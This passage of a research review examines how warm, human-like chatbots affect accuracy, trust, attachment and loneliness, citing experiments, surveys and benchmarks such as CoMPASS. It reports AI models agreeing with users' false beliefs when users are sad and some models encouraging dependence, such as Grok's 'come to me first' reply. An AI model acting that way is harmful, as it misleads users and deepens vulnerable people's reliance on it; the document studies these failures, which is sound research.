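The average increase was 7.4 points after adjusting for differences between the tests and the models. It grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief with the question, and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. In the researchers' illustration, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model replies that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm one sympathises and agrees with the user.

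To check whether training of any kind would have caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the same replies in a cold, direct style and trained three of the models on those. The cold models were about as accurate as the originals, and sometimes more accurate. The warm models' replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Warmth is the most likely cause, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways.

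A developer could easily miss the problem, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics. The one exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Telling a model to be warm in its system prompt sometimes caused a similar problem, but a weaker and less consistent one. A railway that adds "be warm and supportive" to its prompt should therefore test the chatbot's accuracy again, including on questions from upset passengers who have misread the timetable.

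No users took part in these accuracy tests, so the researchers measured the models' errors and not anyone's belief, intention or acceptance of wrong answers. But if a chatbot makes more errors, users can act on more wrong answers without trusting it any more than before. If the chatbot in the earlier example gave 7.4 more wrong answers per 100, it would give about 27 instead of 20. If Anna still followed 80% of them and Ben 30%, she would act on about 22 instead of 16, and he would act on about 8 instead of 6.

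The real consequences could be larger or smaller. A kind tone may make an error more convincing to users, or it may make them suspicious. Users are probably least likely to notice an error when the chatbot confirms a false belief they already hold. But messages that combine a personal disclosure with a factual question may be rare, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that commercial systems may use more sophisticated training than theirs.

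### Voice assistants and security risk

A friendly manner may also affect how people think about security risks. KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026) reports that Andrew Chen's team at the University of Kansas surveyed 277 users of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. People who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Human-likeness was related to perceived risk mainly through enjoyment. Chen thinks users judge the technology by how comfortable it makes them feel because they can't easily inspect it.

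The survey measured a belief about risk and an intention to stop using the assistant. The headline goes further, since "disregard" implies that users ignore a danger they should take seriously. The survey also can't establish causation. People who worry that the assistant is recording them may enjoy it less for that reason, and those who worried enough to give it up are missing from a survey of users. Researchers would also need to know how large the risk is before calling the remaining users over-trusting, because a user who relaxes may be careless or may have been needlessly anxious before.

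None of the studies so far counted how many wrong answers people followed. An experiment could do this by randomly assigning people to a plain or a human-like chatbot, planting the same errors in both, and recording which answers they acted on. If people followed more of the human-like chatbot's answers, right and wrong alike, it would have made them less cautious in general, whereas if they followed more of the wrong answers but not more of the right ones, it would have made them worse at spotting errors.

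### Describing AI in human terms

Critics argue that when journalists and companies describe AI with words such as "thinks" and "hallucinates", they lead the public to misjudge what it can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, using articles about language models or about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. They edited each article into two versions with the same content, only one of which describes the system in human terms. For example, one version says that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other refers to "the mechanisms behind them".

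Each of 718 Americans read seven or eight pages in one of the versions. Before and after, they answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing is effective and whether AI is good for society. For 12 of the 13 measures of opinion, the data favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference, and the other was inconclusive.

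Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI and became more negative about its effect on society and less confident in safety testing, so one session of reading can change opinions. But a warning that AI may soon rival nuclear weapons is far stronger than a change of verb, so this result doesn't show that the experiment could detect small effects. When Hou and colleagues looked at language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on only seven of the 13 measures. They also note that human terms might matter more to people who read them for years.

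The questions were about AI in general, not trust in a particular system. Hou and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Inie and colleagues did ask about trust and also found no overall effect of describing AI in human terms. We can't infer much from either result about a chatbot that writes as if it had feelings, because reading about AI is different from talking with it.

### Embarrassing purchases

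Companies that make a chatbot more human usually hope people will use it more, but some users prefer a machine because it won't judge them. Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt (2021), in *That's so Embarrassing!*, asked 169 people to imagine buying either sunscreen or haemorrhoid cream through an online pharmacy's chat. The adviser was called Max, and in half of the conversations it said it was a chatbot. Participants then rated social presence on the five statements about human warmth and contact, and said whether they would use the chat again.

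Revealing that Max was a chatbot lowered social presence by 0.40 points on the seven-point scale. Among people buying sunscreen, each extra point of social presence was associated with a 0.58-point higher intention to use the chat. Among those buying haemorrhoid cream, the figure was 0.24 points.

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that social presence discourages people from using a chatbot for embarrassing purchases. They report that for the cream, revealing the chatbot's identity indirectly raised intention by 0.14 points. But they got this figure by multiplying −0.40 by −0.34, which is the difference between the two products. The indirect effect for the cream itself depends on the 0.24:

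sunscreen: −0.40 × 0.58 ≈ −0.23

haemorrhoid cream: −0.40 × (0.58 − 0.34) ≈ −0.10

By the researchers' estimates, people who felt more presence were still slightly more willing to use the chat for the cream. Embarrassment weakened the appeal of a human-like adviser but did not reverse it. This result concerns only what people said they would do in an imagined purchase. Because the researchers didn't randomly assign presence, the link between presence and intention has the same weakness as in Gnewuch and colleagues' experiment with delays.

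The argument that human-likeness can backfire is stronger when the aim is to get honest answers. Mozafari and colleagues cite research in which people were more willing to disclose sensitive matters to a computer than to a human interviewer. In another study they cite, people gave more socially desirable answers to sensitive questions when the chatbot was more human-like. A clinic asking patients how much they drink might therefore get more honest answers with a less human-like chatbot.

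### Angry customers

A human name and face can also make a chatbot's failures more annoying. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) analysed 461,689 conversations between a mobile phone company's customers and its chatbot in 2016 and 2017. The chatbot had a name, a cartoon of a young woman as its picture and a profile page listing its likes and dislikes. The company had no plainer version for comparison, so the researchers counted how often customers used the chatbot's name, as a sign that they were treating it like a person. Among angry customers, those who used the name more were less satisfied.

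This is weak evidence on its own. Only 7.5% of the conversations ended with a rating, and customers might use the chatbot's name out of exasperation when it keeps misunderstanding them. Crolic and colleagues adjusted for the software's estimate of how well it had understood each customer, but that estimate could be wrong.

Their four experiments are more convincing because they varied the chatbot's human-likeness directly. Angry people were less satisfied with a human-like chatbot than with a plain one, thought less of the company and were less inclined to buy from it. People who weren't angry slightly preferred the human-like version, according to Crolic and colleagues' summary. In an example from Hadi (2019), one of the researchers, people rated the company 3.52 out of 7 on average when the chatbot introduced itself as "Jamie", and 4.12 when it greeted them only on behalf of an automated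 service centre.

Crolic and colleagues' explanation is that a name and a face lead people to expect a more capable helper, and angry people react more harshly when the helper falls short. The harm disappeared when the chatbot solved the problem, and also when people expected less of it from the start, which supports this explanation. An angry passenger whose train isn't running may therefore mind a chatty apology less if it comes with a working alternative.

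Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that human-like design made a chatbot seem no more competent, but they measured competence after the conversation, whereas Crolic and colleagues measured expectations before it. The results seem to conflict, perhaps because a few minutes of use are enough to replace a first impression based on a name and a face. If so, human-likeness should affect trust most when people have little other evidence of what a chatbot can do.

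## How presence and human-likeness bear on emotional attachment

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites recent American surveys in which 4% of adults said they used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among teenagers, 12% used them for emotional support or advice. Critics worry that an agent that seems present and human will draw some of these people into a bond they can't easily leave. The evidence is hard to interpret, partly because researchers use "attachment" to mean several different things.

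### Closeness, one-sided bonds, attachment and dependence

Suppose the widower has a good conversation with the agent and feels close to it for an hour. Researchers often measure this momentary closeness with pictures of overlapping circles, as Kleinert and colleagues did.

If a user's warm feeling toward a chatbot lasts beyond the conversation, the user may have a parasocial bond, a one-sided relationship like a viewer's with a television presenter who doesn't know the viewer exists. Researchers disagree about whether the term fits chatbots. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) defines a person's bond with an AI as one-way. But according to Harvard's D^3 Institute, De Freitas argues that AI companions differ from celebrities because they answer personally and at once. The two views are compatible, since messages can go both ways even if only one party cares about the other. Users may not mind the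 imbalance. In *Beyond Human Bonds* (2026), Nikolajczyk, Dogruel and colleagues interviewed 12 users of the companion chatbot Replika and found that they drew emotional support from it without expecting a mutual relationship.

Psychologists define attachment more strictly, drawing on research on infants and their parents. An attached person turns to a particular figure when upset, feels safer knowing that it is available, suffers when separated from it and doesn't readily accept a substitute. The widower would fit this description if he went to the agent first with bad news and found no comfort in a different agent with the same abilities. Questionnaires often measure less than this. In a study described in PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*, for example, people rated how strong an emotional bond they felt with an AI.

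Emotional dependence means needing an agent to manage one's feelings, to the point that its absence or continued use causes problems. Someone can be fond of an agent without depending on it. Hours of use alone do not establish dependence, because, as *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out, the same amount of use can reflect casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or a central role in coping with distress.

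### How questionnaires measure dependence

The Large Language Model Dependency Scale (LLM-D12) has 12 statements in two parts. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), with no neutral midpoint.

| Part | Sample statements |
| --- | --- |
| Instrumental dependency | "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions"; "I use it sometimes without realizing how much time I spend immersed in it" |
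| Relationship dependency | "I share details about my private life with it"; "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion" |

Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency*, tested a Spanish translation of the dependency scale on 386 adults in Spain who used a language model almost daily or felt they depended on one. The scale's two parts had reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.85, and a factor analysis supported keeping them separate. The statement about losing track of time fitted least well with the other instrumental statements, perhaps because it applies just as much to chatting with an AI companion.

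Many older scales adapt the symptoms of addiction, such as preoccupation, withdrawal and failed attempts to cut back. Tran and colleagues object that these scales can give the same score to someone who uses a model all day to work faster and someone who uses it to cope with loneliness. The LLM-D12 distinguishes between these two people. However, both of its relationship statements in the table describe intimacy, not need, so the widower could agree strongly with each and still stop using the agent for a week without difficulty. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* similarly objects that some AI dependence measures mix emotional with practical dependence, while others cover the relationship but include no signs of dependence.

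People may also misjudge their own use. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study in which only 11.8% of people said they used AI for companionship, although 92.9% behaved in companionship-like ways in their conversation logs. Such a wide gap probably arises both because people underestimate how socially they use chatbots and because the researchers counted a lot of ordinary friendliness as companionship.

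### From a warm reply to a feeling of closeness

Researchers propose that an agent's responsive replies can lead to dependence in several steps. The user first feels understood, then confides more, feels closer and comes back, until talking to the agent becomes a habit.

The early steps have experimental support. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments that Alessia Telari, Alessandro Gabbiadini and Paolo Riva published in the *Journal of Social and Personal Relationships*. In the first, 163 Italians chatted for eight minutes about whatever they liked with one of three versions of a chatbot: a warm, human-like version, a factual version that avoided emotional language, or a version with default settings. People who got the warm version felt closer to it, thought it more capable of emotion and reported a greater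 sense of belonging. The default version scored about the same as the factual one.

In the second experiment, the chatbot asked 158 people either small-talk questions or the kind of personal questions that psychologists use to bring strangers closer, and it answered in either the warm or the factual style. Personal questions led people to disclose more. Those who disclosed more found the chatbot more responsive (they felt understood, validated and cared for), and those who found it more responsive felt closer to it. The personal questions increased closeness only through these steps, whereas the warm style had a strong effect of its own. In this experiment disclosure came before the feeling of being understood, so each probably increases the other, as supportive answers make it easier to disclose more.

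Telari's team assigned the styles at random, so the warm version did increase closeness. It is less certain that people felt closer because they felt understood. The instructions for the warm version also called for human-like replies, so either the warmth or the human-likeness could have produced the effect. People also rated the chatbot's responsiveness and their own closeness after the same short chat, and "it cared about me" is similar in meaning to "I felt close to it".

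### Two weeks with an early Replika

In *Connect With Me*, Christoforakos, Feicht and colleagues (2021) measured social presence, anthropomorphism and people's bond with a chatbot. In August 2020, 58 people chatted with Replika for at least five minutes a day for two weeks. They then rated 17 statements about how connected they felt to it, such as "I feel that my Replika and I can communicate well with each other". The average rating was 2.12 out of 5, so most people felt only a weak connection. Replika was much less fluent then than chatbots are now.

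Those who felt more connected also reported more social presence (r = 0.71) and found Replika more human-like on the Godspeed word pairs (r = 0.63). These two perceptions correlated with each other at 0.67, so part of each figure may belong to the other. Removing the overlap gives a rough idea of what each perception contributes:

presence and connection, holding human-likeness constant: r ≈ 0.50

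human-likeness and connection, holding presence constant: r ≈ 0.30

The bond was therefore somewhat more closely tied to feeling that someone was there than to finding the chatbot human-like, although with only 58 people the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it would fit the case of the widower, who feels accompanied by an agent that he doesn't believe has feelings.

Christoforakos and colleagues also ran a mediation analysis, which found that people who chatted with Replika for longer felt more connected (standardised coefficient 0.39), with an indirect effect of 0.26 through social presence. But the researchers did not assign chatting time or social presence, and people who liked Replika from the start would have had reason to talk to it longer and rate it higher on every measure.

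In Hu and colleagues' study of a social companion AI, as summarised by Freire and colleagues, users who found the companion more human-like and better tailored to them were more attached to it. In the statistical model, a greater sense of control and more trust explained this link. The role of control suggests that people bond with a companion partly because they can shape it, which they can't do with a friend. But the link may also run the other way, since attached users may simply see their companion in a better light.

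People who don't bond with an agent sometimes say this is because it lacks human qualities. In *Investigating user perceptions of commercial virtual assistants*, 18 of 26 interviewees reported no emotional attachment to their voice assistant. One complained that it could never check on a user who was feeling sad, and another said it only answered questions and had no emotion. Modern companions can check on a sad user, and some send messages unprompted.

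### Whether closeness becomes a habit

The evidence that closeness leads to habitual use is much weaker. In Christoforakos and colleagues' study, closeness to Replika on the seven-point circle scale rose from 1.82 on the first day to 2.31 on the last among the 24 people compared. Nearly all of the increase came in the first three days. Meanwhile, average daily use fell from about 18.5 minutes to 8.5.

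Guingrich and Graziano tested habit more directly in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished. Four weeks later, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Of these, 14 Replika users (22%) had carried on after the study, compared with 40 word-game players (62%). At the time of the survey, six people were still using Replika and 26 were still playing word games.

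This is good evidence that using a companion chatbot doesn't become a habit for most people who try it. It is weaker evidence about dependence, since someone can do a crossword every morning for years and not be upset to miss one. Some of the six remaining Replika users could also have come to need it. The participants were paid to use Replika, whereas most people who download a companion chatbot do so because they want one.

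Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues with 149 people. In it, 89 were told to talk to a chatbot daily about social and emotional matters, and the other 60 used AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. People who saw it as more human-like were moderately more attached.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

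*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The participants and ChatGPT exchanged more than 300,000 messages.

The researchers assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, non-personal matters or anything they liked, which made nine groups. Participants assigned to personal or non-personal topics received a new prompt each day. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

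None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. If the three modes had equal numbers, a comparison between two of them had about an 80% chance of detecting a Cohen's d of 0.22. An engaging voice is a human-like cue, so the null result is fairly strong evidence that such a cue doesn't greatly increase loneliness or dependence over a month of modest use. It is weaker evidence about companion chatbots, because ChatGPT isn't marketed as one and, according to MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?*, only a small group of participants had emotional or personal conversations with it.

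Participants had to talk for at least five minutes, and those who chose to talk for much longer were lonelier, saw other people less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. Guingrich and Graziano describe these associations as small. They seem the most worrying of the results, but they can't show that heavy use does harm.

The reason is that participants decided for themselves how long to talk. Suppose a chatbot has no effect on loneliness whatsoever, and 1,000 people use it. Of these, 300 are lonely and score 3 on a loneliness scale, while the other 700 score 2. If 60% of the lonely people become heavy users but only 20% of the others do, the groups look like this:

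| | Heavy users | Light users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lonely people (score 3) | 180 | 120 |
| Other people (score 2) | 140 | 560 |
| Average loneliness | 2.56 | 2.18 |

Heavy users are 0.38 points lonelier, although the chatbot made nobody lonely. Researchers can reduce this confounding by comparing people who were equally lonely at the start, but loneliness also changes during a study. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, and adjusting for their starting score won't correct for that. The direction of cause is even harder to establish for emotional dependence, because a person who comes to need the chatbot will use it more. A better experiment would assign some people to use the chatbot for five minutes a day and others for an hour.

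Participants in all conditions of Fang and colleagues' study also reported slightly less loneliness by the end. Every group used ChatGPT, so the drop could be due to the chatbot, the season or people's tendency to report feeling better towards the end of a study.

### Comparisons with a game, a diary and a stranger

Guingrich and Graziano tested whether chatbots help or harm by comparing Replika users with people who played word games. After three weeks, the groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health (satisfaction with friendships, family and community) or reported effects on their relationships. With about 78 people per group, the trial could have missed effects smaller than a Cohen's d of 0.45, so it rules out large average effects but not modest ones.

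One difference was that Replika users expressed more desire for company on days 7 and 14, averaging about 1.95 out of 5 compared with about 1.5 among the players. The gap was no longer significant by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret this desire as a wish to connect with other people, but participants rated only whether they wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now", so a Replika user who agreed could have been thinking of Replika.

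People who wanted company more at the start saw Replika as more human-like over the following weeks (rank correlation ρ = 0.40). This fits Epley and colleagues' idea that wanting company leads people to see minds in things. Initial loneliness was unrelated to how human-like Replika seemed (ρ = 0.03), perhaps because some lonely people have given up looking for company. People who saw Replika as more human-like also said it had affected their social life more, usually for the better.

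Guingrich and Graziano conclude from a mediation model that chatbots have social effects through anthropomorphism. However, they measured these effects by asking participants what they believed Replika had done for them. Participants who found Replika more human-like didn't score significantly differently on the separate social health questionnaire. Word-game players who saw their game as more human-like also credited it with more influence (ρ = 0.33), though a game like Wordle is unlikely to affect friendships by seeming to have a mind. Some people probably just give higher ratings to whatever they enjoyed.

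*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC, 2026) reports a later trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

This result counts against the claim that companions relieve loneliness, because the chatbot was highly supportive and the human partner was only a stranger. Responsiveness may not be enough, since a fellow student can also introduce people to others or meet them for coffee, and a chatbot can't. The trial could also have missed a small benefit of the chatbot, because each group had only about 100 people.

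Other studies report benefits. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes one, and Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which some users credited companions with reducing their loneliness or easing suicidal thoughts. Freire and colleagues also list opportunities for self-expression as a benefit. These accounts deserve weight even if the average effect over several weeks is close to zero, because an average can include a few people who had no other help available when they needed it. They don't show that a companion works better than other forms of help. Short-term relief is the best-supported benefit, and Telari's team found something similar after only eight minutes.

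Evidence over longer periods is less encouraging, but it is also weaker evidence of cause. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. According to 404 Media, the study surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months. Lonely people tended to turn to chatbots for companionship, and those who did tended to become lonelier. Surveying the same people repeatedly helps establish which change came first. However, participants chose for themselves whether to use chatbots, and people whose lives are getting worse may start using one before their loneliness peaks.

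### Addiction, grief and attachment

*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) proposes treating intense chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that could contribute to psychosis in vulnerable people. It draws on early clinical observations, which can identify a danger but can't establish how common it is. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports research in which some users showed addictive patterns that affected their daily lives, and suggests that chatbot design contributes to them.

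Losing a companion app is a natural test of attachment, because distress at separation is one of the marks of attachment. After the company behind the companion app Soulmate announced its closure, some users described losing a relationship and reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to research that Nguyen and colleagues cite. Mere politeness to a machine does not easily explain these accounts.

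Users' distress at losing a companion doesn't settle whether they were attached to it, since people also grieve for a house or an online game. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* notes that distress may be an expected response to the sudden loss of a support service, and partly a matter of consumer protection. Other signs of attachment would be more informative. Researchers could ask whether users had turned to Soulmate first when upset, and whether a new companion with the same memories and manner consoled them. If it did, they may have needed the service more than that particular companion.

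De Freitas regards AI companions as objects of attachment and distinguishes secure from dysfunctional attachment. In this view, reliable support from a companion can be good for people, while inconsistent responses can make them anxious. If so, a company could cause harm by abruptly changing a companion's manner as well as by making it too appealing.

### Signs of reliance in real conversations

Conversation logs avoid some of the problems of questionnaires. Nguyen and colleagues analysed conversations donated by users of Character.AI and Replika. They removed role-playing stories, because a desperate message in one may belong to a fictional character, and kept 114 conversations from 110 adults. Five people marked each conversation for 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance and, separately, for signs of harm. The researchers defined overreliance as reliance that was compulsive, crowded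 out other people or weakened the user's own judgement, rather than as a large amount of support.

| Finding | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Conversations with at least one overreliance behaviour | 63.2% |
| Users' messages with such a behaviour | 9.8% |
| Conversations with visible harm | 10.5% |

A single message was enough for a conversation to count towards the 63.2%, so a long conversation could qualify even if almost everything in it was ordinary. The figure therefore doesn't mean that most users are overreliant. Harm appeared in about 12 of the 114 conversations. No single behaviour was reliably associated with harm, and the same behaviour looked more worrying when the user was also distressed, deferred to the companion or had little other support.

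These conversations are limited evidence of dependence. Dependence develops over time, but among the 63 people whose logs had usable dates, half of the histories covered about two and a half hours or less. People who donate their chats may also have less to hide than others, or be unusually devoted to their companions. And researchers can't tell from a log whether someone who wrote "I can't cope without you" slept badly that night or went out with friends.

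The most serious reports concern individual cases. The mother of a 14-year-old boy alleges in a lawsuit that her son became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrew from offline activities before dying by suicide. Average results from a trial of paid adult participants can't rule out such a case, though the case itself can't show how often companions contribute to harm.

### Who appears more vulnerable

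DIGIT reports on a Stanford study of more than 1,000 Character.AI users, in which those with smaller social networks were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 users of AI companions and found that loneliness predicted intimacy with the companion, but that the link depended on the user's age and on how insecure their attachments to other people were.

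Attachment anxiety is a form of insecurity that combines a fear of rejection with a strong wish for closeness. In the study that PsyPost describes, people with more of it were more vulnerable to problematic use of conversational AI, such as trying and failing to cut back. The researchers also measured emotional attachment to the AI and anthropomorphism, the latter with statements such as "I think AI is alive". It makes sense that someone who expects people to leave would value a partner that always answers. But like Ciriello and colleagues' survey, this study relied entirely on questionnaires, so it can't show whether anxious people become dependent on chatbots or whether dependence makes people more anxious about rejection.

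The one trial that tested vulnerability found less effect of it than these surveys would suggest. Guingrich and Graziano divided their Replika users into 31 more vulnerable and 47 less vulnerable people. The more vulnerable group had more mental health problems, loneliness and neuroticism, and lower self-esteem and social health, but both groups reported similar effects on their social lives. With so few people, the comparison could reliably detect only differences with a Cohen's d of about 0.65 or more. The trial also measured how much people thought Replika had affected their relationships, not whether they had come to need it.

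## Ways to lower human-likeness or limit its effects

Developers who worry that some users will trust a chatbot too much, or come to depend on it, could make it seem less human. They could check whether the change worked by asking users to rate every new version, but this is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to score a chatbot's replies automatically.

### Scoring text without asking users

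Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, introduced a score for how far a sentence describes something as if it were human. A program hides the name of the thing and uses a language model to estimate which pronouns would fit the gap:

AnthroScore = log (probability of a human pronoun / probability of a non-human pronoun)

In one high-scoring sentence, "the system must decide whether to admit it or reject it", where "it" is a computing job. With "the system" hidden, "he" or "she" fits well, because people usually do the deciding. If the human pronouns are three times as probable as "it", the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A score of 0 means that the two are equally probable.

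Two of the researchers judged 400 sentences without seeing the scores, and the sentences they considered anthropomorphic were more likely to score above average. But the score depends on a sentence's wording and not on what it claims, so a warning against anthropomorphism that begins "Large language models don't actually think" also scored high.

AnthroScore suits news articles and users' descriptions of a chatbot. It can't score a reply such as "Hello!", which doesn't describe anything. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, therefore score the tone of the reply itself. Their program puts "He said", "She said" and "It said" in front of the reply and uses GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how probable each combination is:

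HumT = log (probability of "He said" or "She said" plus the reply / probability of "It said" plus the reply)

"Hello!" gets a positive score because, in the text GPT-2 learned from, people say hello far more often than things do. If the first two combinations together were 1.5 times as probable as the third, the score would be log 1.5, or about 0.41. Computer code gets a negative score. The railway's chatty reply would probably score higher than its plain one, because text with warm words and pronouns, especially "I", tends to score higher.

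HumT correlates at 0.87 with a similar score for social closeness, which compares phrases such as "My friend said" with "The stranger said". The correlation doesn't show that users feel closer to a chatbot with a high HumT score, because GPT-2 produced both scores.

### How well the scores match people's impressions

*Comparing Automatic Metrics with Human Perceptions* describes a pilot study in which people used three chatbots built on language models. Their impressions were "not well aligned" with a recently proposed automatic measure of anthropomorphism.

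Three chatbots are too few to show that a measure is useless, but there are good reasons to expect its scores to differ from users' ratings. HumT uses only the first 300 characters of a reply, whereas users judge the whole conversation. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked people what had made a chatbot seem human or not, the most common answers concerned the flow of the conversation and whether the chatbot understood them. Removing a chatbot's greetings and apologies could lower its score without changing the flow or how well it understands users. A developer can reasonably use a score to find replies worth checking or to compare two drafts, but not to replace users' ratings.

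Developers can also have a language model judge the replies. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), the AI judges of anthropomorphism agreed fairly well with one another (0.53), but their agreement with people was slightly worse than chance (−0.11). *AnthroDial* (2026) had better results. People and two AI judges rated six models on everyday chat, and all three put the same model first, with one tie, and the same two last. Human raters gave the weakest model 0.63 and the others between 0.89 and 1.00, so part of the ranking was easy. The judges disagreed about the order in the middle, which matters most to a developer comparing two similar versions.

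### Testing whole conversations

A chatbot may answer one question neutrally and start talking about its feelings three messages later. To capture such changes, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model play the user in conversations of five exchanges in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025). They wrote 960 opening messages about friendship, life coaching, careers and general planning. Many invited a human-like answer, for example by asking about the chatbot's childhood. Three other models checked each reply for 13 behaviours, including claims of emotion, claims to have a body, and empathy. A behaviour counted if two of the three models found it. A program counted pronouns to measure a fourteenth behaviour, the use of words such as "I" and "we".

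The four models tested (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large) behaved alike. Relationship-building, such as empathy and validation of the user's feelings, was the most common kind of human-like behaviour, followed by first-person pronouns. Human-like behaviour was most frequent in conversations about friendship. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the first exchange, and single-question tests would have missed these.

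The AI judges agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. For empathy this is a low standard, because pairs of raters agreed only 56% of the time on whether a message showed any.

The researchers also tested whether the behaviours affect real users by assigning 1,101 people to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro whose system prompt called for either many or few human-like behaviours. On the Godspeed questionnaire, the version prompted for many averaged 4 out of 5 and the version prompted for few averaged 3.25. The published statistics imply about a 71% chance that a random user of the more human-like version gave a higher rating than a random user of the other. But nobody rated the model without such a prompt. Some of the gap may come from making one version more human-like than usual, so the experiment doesn't show how much toning down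 an ordinary chatbot would lower its rating.

### When a simulated user becomes attached

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to a user who grows more attached over a conversation. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4 played four characters, including Ray, a recently widowed retiree who begins with small talk. In separate conditions, the character increasingly treated the chatbot as human, expressed affection for it, relied on it for decisions and company, or did all three. In a control condition, the character did none of these. The researchers ran 800 conversations, each up to 12 exchanges long, across eight models.

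Claude Sonnet 4 also scored every reply as 0 (keeps a boundary), 1 (neutral), 2 (mildly reinforcing) or 3 (actively reinforcing). The table shows averages over all five conditions.

| Model | Anthropomorphism | Attachment | Dependency | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
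| GPT-5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Grok Fast (older) | 0.83 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Even the highest overall average is only about neutral, but the worst replies were worse than the averages show. When the character escalated in all three ways, Gemini 3 Flash and the Grok models averaged above 1.5 by the twelfth exchange, while both Claude models stayed below 0.5. Grok 4.1 Fast told one user, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here". Models from the same company scored similarly regardless of size, which suggests that the company's training matters more than model size.

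The sizes of these differences depend heavily on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 52% of replies a score of 0, while a second judge, GPT-5.2, gave only 9% that score. The highest overall average was 7.1 times the lowest with the first judge and 2.4 times with the second. Escalating in all three ways significantly raised the scores of six models with the first judge but only four with the second. However, the two judges ranked the models almost identically, so the Claude models' low scores probably don't come from a Claude judge favouring other Claude models.

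No human rated the replies. The simulated users also had instructions to keep escalating no matter what the chatbot said, so CoMPASS can't show whether a real person would pull back when a chatbot sets a boundary.

### Removing claims of feeling

*Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 ways to make a text less human-like, drawn from earlier papers and from chatbot replies rewritten by 350 Americans. There is little evidence that they work, as only five of the 11 papers that proposed such changes tested whether they reduced anthropomorphism.

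An obvious change is to remove claims of feeling, such as "I'm sorry". Users may not miss them. When Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky asked people to compare answers, one participant objected to an AI implying it was sorry, since it doesn't feel anything.

Removing explicit claims of feeling isn't enough to stop people from seeing a chatbot as humanlike. Most people in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' ten-country survey rated their chatbot as humanlike, even though it had instructions not to claim emotions. The version of Gemini that people found less human differed in many behaviours at once, so that experiment doesn't show how much claims of feeling contributed.

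Some of the other changes could do harm. For example, people who rewrote replies often deleted useful hedges such as "maybe" because expressing doubt seemed human.

### Training for a less human tone

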